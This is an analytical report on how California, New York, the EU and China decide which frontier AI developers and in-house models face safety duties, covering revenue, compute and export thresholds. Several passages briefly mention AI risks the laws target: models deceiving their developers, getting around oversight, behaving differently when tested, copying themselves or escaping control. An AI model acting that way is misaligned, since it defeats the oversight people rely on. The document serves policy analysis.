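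DeepSeek is in a similar position. In March 2025 it published a theoretical revenue of about $562,000 a day, assuming every user paid full price. That would be $205 million a year, but its real revenue was much lower. Its founder also controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose fees would count toward its revenue under the affiliate rule. But Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the compute threshold, so its revenue did not matter.

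| Developer | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates? | Known model above 10^26 operations? | Tier on these figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Yes | Yes, Grok-3 | Large frontier developer |
| Safe Superintelligence | No, in 2025 | None disclosed by the end of 2025 | Lighter tier at most |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Almost certainly not, in 2025 | None disclosed by the end of 2025 | Lighter tier at most |
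| Zhipu | No, in 2024 | No, in 2025 | Neither |
| MiniMax | No, in 2025 | No, in 2025 | Neither |
| DeepSeek | Probably not from AI; High-Flyer's fees would also count | No, in October 2025 | Neither |
| ByteDance | Yes | No, in mid-2025 | Neither; large once it trains one |

These figures are a year or more old, and newer models may have passed the threshold. Among Chinese developers, Zhipu would enter the lighter tier if it trained a model above 10^26 operations while its revenue was still below $500 million. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, would go straight into the higher tier because its other businesses earn far more than that.

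No developer in the table is confirmed to be in the lighter tier. For now, the revenue test may therefore exempt very few companies, perhaps none, which would make it a smaller gap than the compute threshold. The lack of confirmed cases also leaves lawmakers with little evidence of whom the test protects.

### The case for sparing small firms

Laws often exempt small businesses from paperwork. Bommasani and colleagues cite a federal record-keeping rule that excludes businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue. Writing a framework and assessing risks costs smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. Even *More on SB 53*, which finds the exemption illogical, accepts that it could stop the law from protecting established companies against new competitors.

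Anthropic supported the exemption in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in its September analysis. Anthropic argued that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That is a good reason for the compute test but a weak one for the revenue test, because the revenue test affects only companies that have already trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

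Companies that meet the compute threshold but fall below the revenue threshold are also hard to see as small in the usual sense. An earlier version of SB 53 included a finding that the compute threshold "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars", but the amendments that introduced the revenue test removed it. A company with that much to spend on a training run can probably afford a few safety staff.

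The exemption will become easier to defend as compute gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $70 million now would cost about $2 million in ten years, and a small company or research institute might well attempt one. The revenue test would exempt these developers from the full duties even if the legislature were slow to raise the compute threshold.

### Revenue and danger

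The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made the main argument against the test in September 2025. They wanted the bill to "focus on model risk, not developer size", because a small company can build a dangerous model. They quoted the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which called thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable" because such thresholds could miss important small developers while catching large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

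The second half of that objection is weak against SB 53, because a large company that is only experimenting will not use 10^26 operations. The first half is stronger, but DeepSeek, the example chosen by the Working Group and the trade groups, does not fit it. A law with no revenue test would also have missed DeepSeek, because its models used too little compute.

A better example is a well-funded laboratory that trains a very capable model and sells nothing. The laws define catastrophic risk to include harm from a model's development and storage as well as its use. A thief could steal an unreleased model, or the model could escape its developer's control, before it earned any revenue. Revenue is some indication of how many people use a model, and wide use gives more people a chance to misuse it. But a free model may have millions of users and no revenue.

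Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the expensive ones the bill covered. A year later he signed a law that also focuses on the most expensive models and reserves most of its duties for the developers with the highest revenue.

Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can bear the cost of a duty, but a poor measure of whether its model is dangerous. That would justify a lighter version of each duty for small developers, such as a shorter risk assessment, but it does not justify exempting them entirely from assessing catastrophic risk.

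### Regulating developers by their research spending

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed regulating the company instead of the model. He argued that a fixed compute threshold would eventually cover smaller firms that might be unable to comply. A company also lasts longer and is easier to identify than a model, because developers change their models almost weekly and future models may learn continuously.

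In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) developed this into a trigger under which a law could apply to any company whose annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, exceeds a certain amount. They compared this with banking and insurance, where American regulators supervise whole companies because risky products change too quickly for rules on each one. They expected the trigger to cover five to ten firms in the United States.

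Their main evidence against a compute trigger is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024. It outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Under their proposal, a regulator could look at all of a developer's models, including small ones, and at company-wide practices, such as how the developer guards its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff.

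California came close to this approach. Under the July version of SB 53, a developer that passed the thresholds also had duties for its smaller foundation models, although its safety protocol could exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk. The September amendments limited the duties to models above 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer that releases a small but very capable model therefore has no duty to report on it unless the model's own compute passes the threshold.

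A spending trigger, set for example at $1 billion a year, would also remove most of the time lag.

| Company | Revenue | AI research spending | Above $500 million of revenue? | Above $1 billion of research spending? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory with no product | $0 | $1.5 billion | No | Yes |
| Bank that trains one frontier model | $20 billion | $200 million | Yes | No |
| Start-up that distils a rival's model | $30 million | $40 million | No | No |

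A spending test would cover the laboratory and exempt the bank, which is the better result in both cases if the purpose is to supervise companies at the leading edge of research. Neither test covers the start-up, so a spending trigger would still miss capable models that cost little to develop. It would miss more of them as better algorithms lowered development costs.

Spending is also harder to measure than revenue. A company has to decide how much of an engineer's salary counts as AI research, how to value shares paid to staff, and how to price compute received from an investor as credit. Each choice gives it some room to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds because developers could exploit unclear counting rules, and a spending threshold would have a milder version of the same weakness. But accountants have long experience with research budgets, which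 many companies already report for tax purposes.

California could add a spending test while keeping its compute and revenue tests. For example, a frontier developer could count as large if it had either $500 million in revenue or a certain amount of research spending. A well-funded laboratory with no sales would then count as large, while a small company that trained one cheap model above the compute threshold still would not.

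The Department of Technology's annual recommendations can cover the definition of a large frontier developer and propose measures other than compute and revenue. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. The choice may also matter elsewhere, since New York copied California's definition and Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

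## China's duties for services offered to the public

The Interim Measures, which the Chinese central government adopted in July 2023, apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of the developer's revenue or training compute. In some cases it is difficult to tell whether they apply, because the Measures do not define "the public" and because a developer that supplies only the model may not be providing a service.

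### What changed after the April 2023 draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published the first draft of the rules for generative AI services on 11 April 2023. The final version was narrower and more lenient. *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023) compares the two.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
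| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the mainland public receives no service |
| Security assessment | Before any generative AI product serves the public | Only for services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Provider must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
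| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Retrain the model or take similar measures, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' identity | Provider must verify it | No such duty in the Measures |

The exemption in Article 2 matters most for frontier models. Duan and colleagues expect it to reduce costs during model development and to reassure companies that use generative AI only to speed up their own staff's work. Article 2 also gives priority to any special rules on news, film and television, and artistic creation.

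### Security assessment and filing

Article 17 requires a security assessment and algorithm filing only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase predates generative AI, and rules from 2018 apply it to forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, livestreaming and other services that let the public express opinions or can move people to act. Regulators apply the phrase broadly, and most public chatbots go through the assessment and filing, although a chatbot that answers one person in private does not fit the 2018 list well.

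A provider with its own model files the service with the national regulator, but an app that directly calls a model someone else has filed needs only to register with the local office. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions by the end of October. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) listed DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among the services filed as of March 2025, and filings have more than tripled since then. Apps already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

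Whether a company needs a full filing or can register instead depends on its control of the model, according to AppInChina's commercial guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. A company that fine-tunes a model's parameters, or runs an open-source model itself, probably needs the full filing. If it only writes its own instructions for a model that has already been filed, it may be able to register. The amount of compute makes no difference, so a start-up that fine-tunes a published model on a single chip may have to file. In the EU, the same start-up would fall far below the one-third compute threshold at which a company that modifies a model usually becomes a provider.

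ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* reports that the process typically takes two to five months. A weakness it identifies that matters more for frontier models is that the registers list families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 share one entry. Article 17 requires providers to update their filings, yet few developers refiled updated models in 2022 and 2023. The regulator's latest notice, which covers two months, records a change to the details of only one filed service. A developer may therefore be able to put a much more capable model behind an existing chatbot without a new review.

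App stores help enforce the rules. In November 2026, Apple added a page to its developer website for declarations about generative AI apps distributed in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

### Model suppliers and foreign services

Article 22 covers supply through an API, so the company that offers a model and the company that builds a chatbot on it can both be providers of that chatbot. In practice, the model company files its model and the chatbot company registers.

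Duan and colleagues expect that the technical measures Article 20 allows against foreign services will mainly be blocking the website or app. They add that a mainland company that builds a foreign service into its own public product must itself comply, and that regulators can punish it for not doing so.

Early on, according to the law firm Covington (2023), app stores removed several generative AI apps, many of which relied on services abroad. Meanwhile, leading Chinese cloud companies were offering foreign open-source models to local developers. A model's foreign origin seems to have mattered less than whether someone in China controlled it.

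Foreign companies can also use the filing system. A headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple's AI features completed filing for its tablets and laptops that November. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so the Measures impose no duties on them, however capable their models are.

### From training to launch

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It uses the model internally for several months, then licenses it to a factory, and finally launches a public chatbot.

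| Stage | Duties under the Interim Measures | Other Chinese rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | None | General law on personal data, data security and copyright; ethics review for some research |
| Use by the laboratory's own staff | None | As above |
| Licence for the factory's internal work | Probably none | As above |
| Preparation for the chatbot | Security assessment and filing | As above |
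| Public launch | All the provider's duties, including complaints and illegal content | Labelling rules as well |
| Later upgrade | Update to the filing, though providers seem to do this rarely | As above |

The first duty under the Measures is the security assessment, which comes after the model is finished. The draft required the assessment before launch. Article 17 no longer specifies the timing, but in practice regulators still require the assessment first. Baidu, for example, opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, after receiving approval.

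The rules on training data affect developers before launch. Article 7 requires a provider to use lawful data during pre-training and to have consent, or another legal basis, for personal information. Because data is hard to remove from a finished model, a developer planning a Chinese launch has good reason to follow Article 7 from the start. A developer with no such plan can ignore Article 7, but not the general laws behind it. If it later decides to launch in China, it may have to retrain its model.

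### In-house use

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts a company that uses its model only internally, even if the model is the most capable in China and does much of the company's research. The EU and California impose some duties before a model is released, but the Interim Measures impose none.

A limited test is harder to classify. A developer might invite 10,000 outsiders to try a model before launch. These testers are not the general public, but the Measures set no minimum number of users. A regulator could reasonably treat a test that anyone can apply to join as a public service.

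Some in-house use may soon come under rules for particular industries. Financial regulators are drafting guidelines for AI in banks and insurance companies, according to the privacy association IAPP. A risk committee would have to approve high-risk uses, and companies would have to file their use of outside models with the internet regulator. These rules would apply even if the public had no access to the model.

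### Sales to businesses only

A supplier that sells only to businesses is less certain to avoid the Measures. It could argue that a manufacturer's engineers are not the public, and the exemption for companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public supports this argument. But Article 22 expressly includes services supplied through an API, and a business customer may build a public product on the service.

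In practice, many business suppliers register. According to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, 1,104 of the 3,739 generative tools registered in April 2025 were business products with API access. The 3,739 total is much larger than the 346 filed services, apparently because it includes a broader register of algorithms. The figures do not prove that the suppliers were legally obliged to register. A filed model is also easier to sell, because customers who use it in a public app can take the simpler local route.

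A supplier is safest when its contracts limit the model to its customers' internal work. If a customer opens the model to the public anyway, that customer becomes a provider. Whether the supplier also becomes one may depend on what it knew and whether it kept control of the model.

### Service only to users abroad

A Chinese company that serves only foreign users falls outside the Measures, because Article 2 covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. ChinaTalk confirms that the registers leave out overseas operations. The company must still comply with the law where its users are, including the AI Act if it sells in the EU.

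The company must still keep mainland users out. An app that is available in Chinese and accepts mainland phone numbers would be hard to present as a foreign service. No published test sets how much accidental use from the mainland would bring a service under the Measures.

### Open weights without a hosted service

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that users can then run the model without the developer's app or API.

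Neither the Measures nor the regulator's notices make clear whether a developer that publishes a model's weights but runs no chatbot or API counts as a provider. The stronger argument is that it does not, because it has published a technology and does not provide a service that generates content. A company that runs the model for the public would then be the provider, which fits AppInChina's advice that such a company needs a full filing. A regulator could reply that Article 22 covers services provided by "other means" as well as APIs, and that a public download reaches more people than many chatbots do.

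The question has seldom arisen because large open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek, also run public chatbots and have filed them. It could matter more for a laboratory that wants to influence the field without running a consumer business. Such a laboratory would probably have no duty under the Measures to assess its model before publishing the weights, and it could not recall them afterwards.

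Policy on open weights is also unsettled. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July speech President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source and for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government supports open models but has not decided how to balance them against security.

### What the regulators check

The Chinese assessment mainly covers content and data. Under Article 4, generated content must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not incite subversion, endanger national security or spread false and harmful information. Providers must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies control of information as a central goal of China's early rules on algorithms and AI.

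The *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services* of February 2024 turn these aims into tests. As Morrison Foerster explains, they cover the security of the training data, the model and the provider's safeguards. They list 31 risks in five groups, such as discrimination and violations of socialist values. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything.

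The EU's stricter duties and the American laws focus more on severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control. The Chinese requirements advise providers to pay attention to systems that might deceive humans or copy themselves, and to the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but they set no question bank or pass mark for these risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 discusses loss of control at greater length, but it is voluntary.

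A Chinese assessment might uncover a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, because the explanation could be illegal content. It is much less likely to reveal that a model can carry out a long cyberattack by itself or behaves differently when it detects a test. A developer can therefore pass the assessment without doing the evaluations that the EU requires for a systemic-risk model.

China's rules are stricter in other respects. Even a two-person company with a public chatbot must handle complaints and illegal content. Article 19 also lets regulators ask any provider for the source, size and type of its training data, whereas California's frontier law does not require this disclosure.

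### Regulators' discretion

The Measures are broadly worded, which gives Chinese regulators much choice over when to act and how strictly. Covington noted in 2023 that they do not define high-risk AI. Article 3 calls for "equal emphasis on development and security" and for different levels of regulation for different services. Regulators could use it to justify either leniency or a crackdown.

Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Measures offer the Chinese public little protection and help the AI industry. On this view, they signal official support and help coordinate the many bodies involved. Nearly all the changes to the April 2023 draft reduced developers' duties, which supports this argument. But regulators have processed more than a thousand filings, which is a real burden for a supposedly permissive system.

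Because regulators have discretion over how much influence on public opinion is too much, a developer cannot calculate how to stay below that limit as it can with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It can still avoid the Measures by offering nothing to the mainland public, but it would then give up the Chinese consumer market.

### Chinese rules with other triggers

Several newer rules apply at other stages of a model's life or depend on how people use it.

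The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 directs the state to support AI while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the article sets no detailed duties for companies. Its main effect is to give later AI rules a firmer basis in statute.

Labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025. Providers must add visible labels to some AI-generated content and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content also have duties, so a social network can fall under these rules even if it has no model.

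Ethics review of AI research can begin before any product exists. On 3 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on this review, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The measures rely mainly on institutions to review their own work. An ethics committee could in principle question a dangerous training run that the Interim Measures would not cover, but the committee would belong to the institution proposing the run.

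China also introduced rules on AI agents and human-like chatbots in July 2026, according to Zhao in *China's new AI rules*. User numbers may matter for the chatbots, since an early account by the newsletter asiabits described compulsory security reviews for services with over a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. IAPP reports that some large platforms suspended their role-play features while reviewing their compliance.

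Compute has also appeared in proposals for a general AI law. In March 2024, a group of legal scholars published a draft with stricter duties for "critical" AI, which would have included foundation models that reached a certain level of compute, number of parameters or scale of use. The draft did not set figures for these levels, and it has no legal force. China's legislature included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500.

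### The October 2026 export controls

The first compute figure with legal effect came from trade policy. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposal as part of China's competition with the United States.

Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that the draft restricts the core technology of a large model if it meets any one of three conditions:

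- training compute of at least 10^26 floating-point operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- ability that ranks among the world's top ten

The compute figure is almost the same as California's, but the alternative conditions make the Chinese trigger much broader. A sparse model with two trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations to train. That is below even the EU threshold, but the model's parameter count would make it a restricted technology. The ranking condition also depends on other models, so a model can drop out of the top ten when a rival releases a better one.

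Rong names three Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. But DeepSeek has published the model's weights, and the draft excludes technology that is already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exclusion does not cover it.

Under the draft, the rules for a restricted model depend on how it reaches users abroad. The table follows the commerce ministry's explanation in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026).

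| Way of supplying a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| API, app, website, hosted software or a light version on the user's device | Not a technology export |
| Installation on a foreign customer's own servers | Subject to export control |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Subject to control, but automatic licence possible |
| First release as open source | Automatic licence |

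A company that serves foreign users only through an API would therefore avoid both the Interim Measures and the proposed export controls.

The ministry gave safety as one of its reasons. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), its spokesperson spoke of preventing loss of control and improper spread, and of keeping AI under human control. The proposed ban on exporting technology for AI-driven malicious code fits that aim, but the treatment of open weights fits it less well. A developer could publish a model worldwide with an automatic licence, yet might need an ordinary licence to install the same model for one foreign customer. For large models, the draft seems better designed to keep valuable technology under Chinese control than to contain dangerous abilities.

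The catalogue was still a draft in early December 2026, but *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, already requires exporters to register before they export any technology listed in it. The requirement took effect on 16 October and covers exports already under way on that date. Companies must register if they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad or pass control of its owner to a foreign entity. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

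The registration form asks for the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that an account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could continue their commercial work as usual.

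The duty to register a change of control would cover cases like Manus, a start-up that built an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026 under foreign investment rules, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over. Rong presents the move to Singapore as an attempt to sell Chinese technology through a foreign shell company. The foreign investment rules are separate from the Interim Measures, so a developer that avoids the public-service trigger could still face intervention by the authorities.

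China therefore has a binding rule that refers to 10^26 operations, but only for exports. A developer that trains a model with more operations than that and keeps it in China does not have to register it under that rule. No Chinese law in force by early December 2026 used training compute as a trigger for requiring safety tests, incident reports or a plan for catastrophic risk.

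## Models used in-house before or instead of release

AI developers often use new models internally before releasing them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. It also cites a 2026 report by the evaluation group METR, which found that developers' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. Some in-house systems help to build their successors. Google has used its coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, to improve its data centres, its chip designs and the training of Gemini.

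China's Interim Measures impose no duties on in-house use of a model until the public in mainland China receives a service. California already regulates in-house use, and New York soon will. In the EU, the treatment of an in-house model depends largely on whether the developer intends to release it there, and how the law treats a model that stays in-house permanently is disputed.

### Placing a model on the EU market

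The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to developers that place a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission, a developer does this when it first supplies the model there in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Copying the model onto one customer's own servers is enough. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so a private sale to a single European bank counts, as does a public launch.

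A model can also reach the EU market through someone else's product. If a customer abroad builds the model into software and sells that software in the EU, the European Commission treats the original developer as the model's provider. If the developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, the Commission treats the customer as the provider instead.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. Once the research leads to a release, the Act applies to the released model. Pistillo notes that it is unclear whether the exclusion covers all the work before release, including pre-training and fine-tuning, or only some of it.

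### The two-week deadline

A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model passes 10^25 operations or once the provider learns that it will, so the two weeks can start well before the model reaches that threshold. Developers reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to notify it as soon as their advance estimate is above the threshold.

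For example, a developer might approve a 100-day run of 5 × 10^25 operations on 1 March and start it on 1 April. At a steady pace, the model would pass the threshold around 20 April, but the notification would be due by 15 March. The notification must include the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. If the provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model as posing systemic risk and impose a fine.

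The Commission expects providers to manage systemic risk from the start of pre-training, so a developer that plans an EU release has duties while the model is still in-house. This position is hard to reconcile with the research exclusion, and a provider could challenge it in court.

A developer that does not intend to supply its model in the EU is not a provider, and has no duty to notify the Commission, unless in-house use itself counts as placing the model on the market. If it decides a year later to release the model there, the two-week notification period, which runs from when the model met the threshold, will have ended long before the developer had any duty to notify. The sensible solution is to start the two weeks when the developer decides to release the model, but the Commission might then get very little warning, because a developer that launched within two weeks of deciding could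 notify after the launch.

### The EU dispute over in-house use

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers in-house use. The argument for coverage that Pistillo finds more persuasive starts from the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with parts such as a user interface and software tools. A company can put a system into service without selling it, because Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use in the Union". Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into such a system has also placed the model on the market. On this reading, an American laboratory that gave engineers in its Paris office an internal coding assistant built on its own model would be the provider of that model in the EU.

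Pistillo also considers the broader argument that any use of a model in the developer's own business places it on the market. An EU regulation on deforestation defines commercial activity in a similar way. But Pistillo acknowledges that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The reading also stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" to cover a tool that never leaves the company.

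Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines follow the same test. The meaning of "essential" is debatable. For instance, AlphaEvolve made Google's data centres more efficient. Google's customers depend on those data centres, but Google was already running them without AlphaEvolve.

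The exception may not help a developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds the condition that the model is not in the systemic-risk class. Recital 97 likewise provides that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

A developer can argue that models used only in-house are not covered, because Article 2(1)(a) refers to both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only to placing on the market for models. A developer could also argue that a model which only helps to design its successor is still in research use under Article 3(63). It would then not legally be a general-purpose model, and so could not be a systemic-risk one.

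A recital cannot override an article. Pistillo applies this principle to reject reading another recital so broadly that it would enlarge the exemption for science. A developer could make the same argument against recital 97.

The Act's purpose favours covering models used in-house. If the Act excluded in-house general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it could still apply to in-house systems built on narrower, less capable models, a result Pistillo calls an enforcement distortion.

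Even if the Act generally covers in-house use, Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a developer specifically builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion still applies after the developer starts using the model. The Act does not define scientific research, but recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo looks to EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that develops better training methods for the company's next product.

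Pistillo recognises that the chemicals analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is used for scientific research on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law counts privately funded and applied research as scientific. The words "specifically" and "sole" are a more reliable guide. A developer that builds a general model and uses it for research among other things meets neither condition, however broadly a court defines science.

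The case for coverage is strongest when staff in the EU use a systemic-risk model for work on which customers depend. It is weakest when an American developer trains a model at home, uses it there only for research and gives its European staff no access, because the model is then not used "in the Union". Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, such as research results shared with a European office. But it refers only to systems, so the duties for models would still apply only if the model were placed on the market. An international developer may therefore be able to avoid those duties by restricting access to its in-house model by location.

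### Duties in California before and after release

SB 53 avoids much of this dispute because it expressly mentions internal use. It is still less demanding than the vetoed SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability before training began. The Forum describes SB 53 as focused on deployment, but several of the law's duties start earlier.

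Once a company starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, it must report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it also meets the revenue condition, it must publish a framework. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, the framework must cover how the company protects the parameters of unreleased models and what it reviews before using a model extensively in-house. It must also address the risk that a model used in-house will get around the company's oversight.

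The law is less clear about incidents during training. Developers must report incidents involving their "frontier models". If a model deceives its developer after 6 × 10^25 operations of training, the developer could argue that it is not yet a frontier model. The state could reply that the law covers anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, so the term already includes unfinished models.

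A developer must publish a transparency report only once it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore let outside specialists test a model for months without publishing a report on it.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they communicate in writing, large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from in-house use. SB 53 leaves the number and thoroughness of these assessments to each developer's own framework, which the law requires it to follow. A framework with an assessment before every major internal use will produce more summaries than one with a yearly review. The California State Assembly's September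 2025 analysis of the bill lists the removal of some risk assessments for internally used models among the late amendments.

The public will not normally see these summaries, because the office must restrict access to them and California's public records law does not cover them. However, the office must publish anonymised annual reports on critical safety incidents, starting by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). These reports could include incidents from in-house use.

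### What links a model to New York

New York's in-house duties are close to California's but slightly stricter. The bill published by the New York State Senate requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Developers must send summaries every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. The responsible office can share the summaries with other government bodies.

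New York, like California, covers developers once they start training a frontier model, although Davis Polk and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* mention only developers that have already trained one.

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's SB 53 has no comparable wording. The RAISE Act defines "deploy" as California does but leaves "developed" and "operating" undefined.

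In the ordinary sense of the word, a company develops a model in New York if it designs or trains the model there. Because "in part" is enough, a Manhattan team that does only the fine-tuning would probably bring the model under the act. A model clearly operates in New York if it runs on chips in a Buffalo data centre. It is less clear whether a model operates there when an employee in New York uses it but the chips are in Texas. "In part" supports the view that it does, but a developer could reply that using a model in a place is different from operating it there.

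The RAISE Act's test applies to each model separately. If a developer trains a model in California and only staff there use it, the model appears to be outside the act, even if the developer sells other models in New York. The model would come under the act once the developer supplied it to New York customers.

The act can require a large frontier developer with a New York project to file a disclosure statement before any release, because the developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. The penalty for not filing can reach $1,000 a day.

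New York's research exemption is narrower than the EU's because it depends on who does the research, and a company's own research does not qualify. The exemption covers academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the location clause could protect the act from challenges under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits a state's power to burden interstate commerce. California may be more exposed to such a challenge, particularly if it demands internal-use summaries from a company that trains and uses its model entirely in Texas.

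| Stage | EU, above 10^25 operations | California, above 10^26 | New York, above 10^26, with a link to the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning the training run | Notification, if the developer plans an EU release | None | None |
| Training | Risk assessment, if the developer plans an EU release | Incident reports, whistleblower protection; framework for large developers | Incident reports; framework and disclosure statement for large developers |
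| Use by the developer's staff | Disputed if there is no planned release | The above, plus internal-use summaries from large developers | The above, plus internal-use summaries from large developers |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Unsettled | No transparency report | No transparency report |
| Supply to a few customers | All provider duties, if the supply is in the EU | Transparency report | Transparency report |

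Two events in 2026 show how these rules work in practice. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) did not apply to either, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations to use in securing their software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026).

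Giving these organisations the model counted as deployment under California's definition, because they were third parties and received it mainly to find weaknesses in their own software, not to evaluate the model. If training took more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic had to publish a transparency report by the time the first organisation gained access, even though few organisations received the model.

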